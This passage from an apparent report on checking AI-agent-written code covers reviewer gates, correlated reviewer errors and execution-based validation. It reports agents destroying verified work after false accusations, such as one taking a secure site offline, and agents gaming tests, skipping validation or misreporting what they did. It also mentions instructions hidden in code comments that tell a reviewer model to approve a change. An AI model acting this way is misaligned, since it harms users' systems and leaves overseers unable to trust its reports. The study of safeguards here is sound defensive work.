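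> 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The gate then accepts 175 of the 200 faulty programs and almost all of the sound ones. About 18% of the accepted programs are faulty, which is hardly better than with no gate.

Resubmission is worthwhile when the agent actually repairs faults. If it fixes half of the rejected faulty programs before each new attempt and leaves sound code alone, the gate accepts 131 faulty programs, compared with 100 after a single review. But it also accepts about 860 sound programs instead of 720, and 13% of the accepted work is faulty. A pipeline should therefore require evidence that the fault is gone, such as a run that used to fail and now succeeds, before it accepts a resubmission.

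### Reviewers that miss the same faults

The 87.5% figure assumes that the reviewer's verdict on the same faulty program can change from one review to the next. If the reviewer instead always catches the same 100 faulty programs and always misses the other 100, resubmitting makes no difference and 50% pass.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect when a team adds reviewers and requires all of them to approve, because more faulty programs get through. Three independent reviewers would let through 12.5% of the faulty programs (0.5³), while three with identical blind spots would let through 50%, the same as one reviewer. The middle row of the table assumes that no reviewer can see the fault in 80 of the programs and that each reviewer has a five-in-six chance of finding each of the other 120, which keeps each reviewer's recall at 50%.

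| Overlap in what reviewers miss | Faulty programs that pass: three attempts, one approval needed | Faulty programs that pass: three reviewers, all must approve |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 175 (87.5%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Partial | 131 (65%) | 81 (40%) |
| Complete | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

If reviewers catch partly overlapping sets of faults, adding a second and third reviewer stops only 19 more faulty programs. If their false alarms are independent, adding them also raises the number of sound programs rejected from 80 to 217. A majority vote among three independent reviewers would reduce those rejections to 22, but it would still catch only half of the faults, because each reviewer is as likely to miss a fault as to find it.

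Two studies measured how much model judges overlap, although on judgements about text rather than code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For k = 9 judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

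Different models can still help if the pipeline uses their differences. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen of models that write and repair code. Choosing the solution most models agreed on discarded correct minority solutions and favoured shared mistakes. Choosing for diversity achieved up to 95% of the gain that independent models would have given. GitHub also found more critical bugs by combining two models than by using the better one alone.

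It is less clear whether giving each reviewer a different perspective also helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used nine combinations of model and perspective but did not confirm that the reported problems were real defects. A team can measure the overlap among its own reviewers by planting faults and counting how many all of them miss. If three reviewers each catch half of 200 planted faults and their errors are independent, all three will miss about 25. A count near 80 means that the second and third reviewers add little.

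### Picking the best-reviewed candidate

Many pipelines generate a large number of candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which makes a reviewer's rare mistakes matter much more. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a leak that the reviewer overlooks, and such a leak always produces the top score. The chance that the winner has a leak is about 10% with ten candidates (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% with 100, even though the reviewer's error rate is the same.

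Ordinary errors have a milder effect. If the errors in a reviewer's scores follow a bell curve and vary as much as the candidates' true quality, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate will be error. Selection on a flawed score happened in both the spaceship competition and the AI scientist systems, which chose experiments by test score.

An agent can also learn what a reviewer accepts if the pipeline passes on the reasons for each rejection. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a comment or variable name might contain instructions for the reviewer to approve the change. The best protection against all of these problems is to check the selected code with evidence that wasn't used to select it, such as fresh held-out data.

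### When an agent believes a false alarm

Rejecting the 80 sound programs would cause nothing worse than delay if the agent recognised that they were sound. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when their work is wrongly blamed for a problem. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either inherited correct work or first built and verified it. It was then told, in a message or file, that this work had caused a later problem, but not how to fix it. The agent could find reasons to keep the work, but it couldn't reach the system containing the facts that would settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

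In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, then removed the certificate from the configuration and took the secure site offline. The researchers measured the damage by replaying a fixed set of events, here 60 connections to the site, on the state the agent left behind.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. In more than half of its damaging runs, Opus 5 had already cited the evidence for keeping the work. Having just built and verified the work gave no clear protection. Average damage was about 1 point lower than when agents had inherited the work, but they resisted the accusation with evidence 7 points less often.

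Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| The agent must find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| The system holds destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same hold, but only when the run record shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% |

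The last safeguard reduced average damage by 74%. But every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The study therefore could not measure how many necessary repairs the safeguards would block.

The damage rates may also be lower for code review, because an agent can often test a reviewer's claim by running the program. But if an agent broke even 20% of the 80 sound programs while trying to fix them, it would send back 16 faulty ones, and the reviewer would accept about eight of those at the next attempt. This can happen in research work too, as when the climate-analysis agent changed correct code after both its reviewers made the same false claim.

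To prevent false alarms, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses a reviewer of agents' plans that approves by default and is instructed not to object to style or a lack of exhaustive checking. This is sensible where a false alarm does more harm than a missed fault, but it would be a poor setting for a leakage check.

### Should validation rest on execution?

Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, proposes that the check on a model-written program must be of a different kind from the generator and rest on deterministic execution. If the same or a similar model judges the program, it may repeat the original mistake and approve it. The studies of shared errors support this concern about repeated mistakes, since changing the model family did not make judges independent.

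*Vestrum* (2026), which searched for useful additions to the software around an agent, provides further support. Having the agent grade its own work against each requirement solved some tasks and lost others, at 1.9 times the cost. Another self-graded check, made before each edit, changed nothing and cost 1.3 times as much. On one benchmark, the search kept a check that compares the agent's notes with the source records and an automatic log of its actions. Reading a log differs from executing the program, but both give a check evidence beyond the model's opinion.

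Di Santi's own experiment shows how thoroughly execution can test code. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs for pricing shop orders and ten for authorising requests, each from a fixed specification. All 20 passed more than 1,000 test cases each. The experiment didn't include a model reviewer, so it doesn't test whether execution works better than model review. For each task, ten passes out of ten are also compatible with a true pass rate as low as 74%, which would produce ten straight passes about 5% of the time.

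The main objection to relying on execution alone is that a run checks only the requirements someone has turned into tests. The pricing specification applies sales tax after the discount. If the law in one place required tax on the full price, all ten programs would pass every test but charge the wrong amount there. Di Santi accepts that passing the tests does not show that a program meets unstated requirements, and that a generator can exploit incomplete tests just as it can a lenient reviewer.

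*AgentLens* (2026) argues that an agent can pass an automatic check while taking brittle shortcuts, skipping required validation or misreporting what it did, and that a model that reads the run record can detect this. The paper's evidence that such a model agrees with people is thin, since it comes partly from informal comparisons. Still, testing the final program would not reveal a skipped validation step that happened to do no harm in that run.

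Running the code is therefore the better way to check any claim that a run can settle, but a model or person has to decide which claims matter. Checking the refund column in the customer script requires both a run without that column and someone who knows when the company pays refunds.

### Arranging the checks

The evidence favours putting cheap checks with definite answers first and using a model reviewer on what remains:

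1. Confirm that the code parses, runs and writes the files it should.
2. Search for known faults such as leakage, because they make every later score misleading.
3. Run a constant prediction, a simple baseline and a few runs with shuffled labels on a sample of the data.
4. Give a model reviewer the task, the plan, the code, the run record and these results, and ask for specific objections that someone can test.

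OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a company's account of its own practice, also divides the work by stage. A small model scores the agent's record before the code leaves the agent, to catch a misunderstood task or an endless loop. An automated reviewer then examines the proposed change, and a separate agent tests what the change does. Each check gets the evidence that suits it, and obviously broken work never reaches the more expensive reviewer.

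Each result should also list which checks ran, which failed and which the system skipped. A single "validated" label hides those differences from the next step.

A pipeline can decide whether to test a verdict by comparing costs. If the test would settle the question, it is worth running when:

> chance the verdict is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong verdict > cost of the test

In the gate example, 44% of rejections are wrong. If an agent wastes two hours on each false rejection, acting on rejections without testing them wastes an average of about 53 minutes per rejection, so a ten-minute test is well worth running. Jin and Chen's filter, which ran the reviewer's proposed fix alongside the original, is a test of this kind. Acceptances are wrong 12.2% of the time. If an accepted fault wastes only an hour, the average loss is about 7 minutes per acceptance, and the same test isn't worth running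 on all of them. It is worth running if the accepted program will be the starting point for a week of experiments.

To use this rule, a team needs error rates from its own pipeline. Du and colleagues propose an evaluation agent that observes and scores decisions without blocking them. Their prototype detected planted faults, which are often easier to find than natural ones, with an F1 of 0.919. A new reviewer could run this way for a few weeks while the team checks a sample of its verdicts. When the team lets the reviewer act, it should follow *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which judges a review by whether the final program is more correct and counts repairs and newly introduced errors separately. A reviewer that leads to 30 repairs and 20 new errors has a net gain of only ten correct programs, which the total number of changes would not show.

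A person should make the decision when no practical run can settle it, for example when reviewers disagree about what a column means or which kind of mistake does more harm. The pipeline should also stop and ask before an agent deletes verified work, or when a reviewer repeats an objection that a test has already failed to confirm. The best time to ask about the task itself is before the agent starts. Rossiello and Subramanian's design lets people review the proposed questions before any code runs, when correcting a misunderstanding takes one sentence instead of a new set of experiments.
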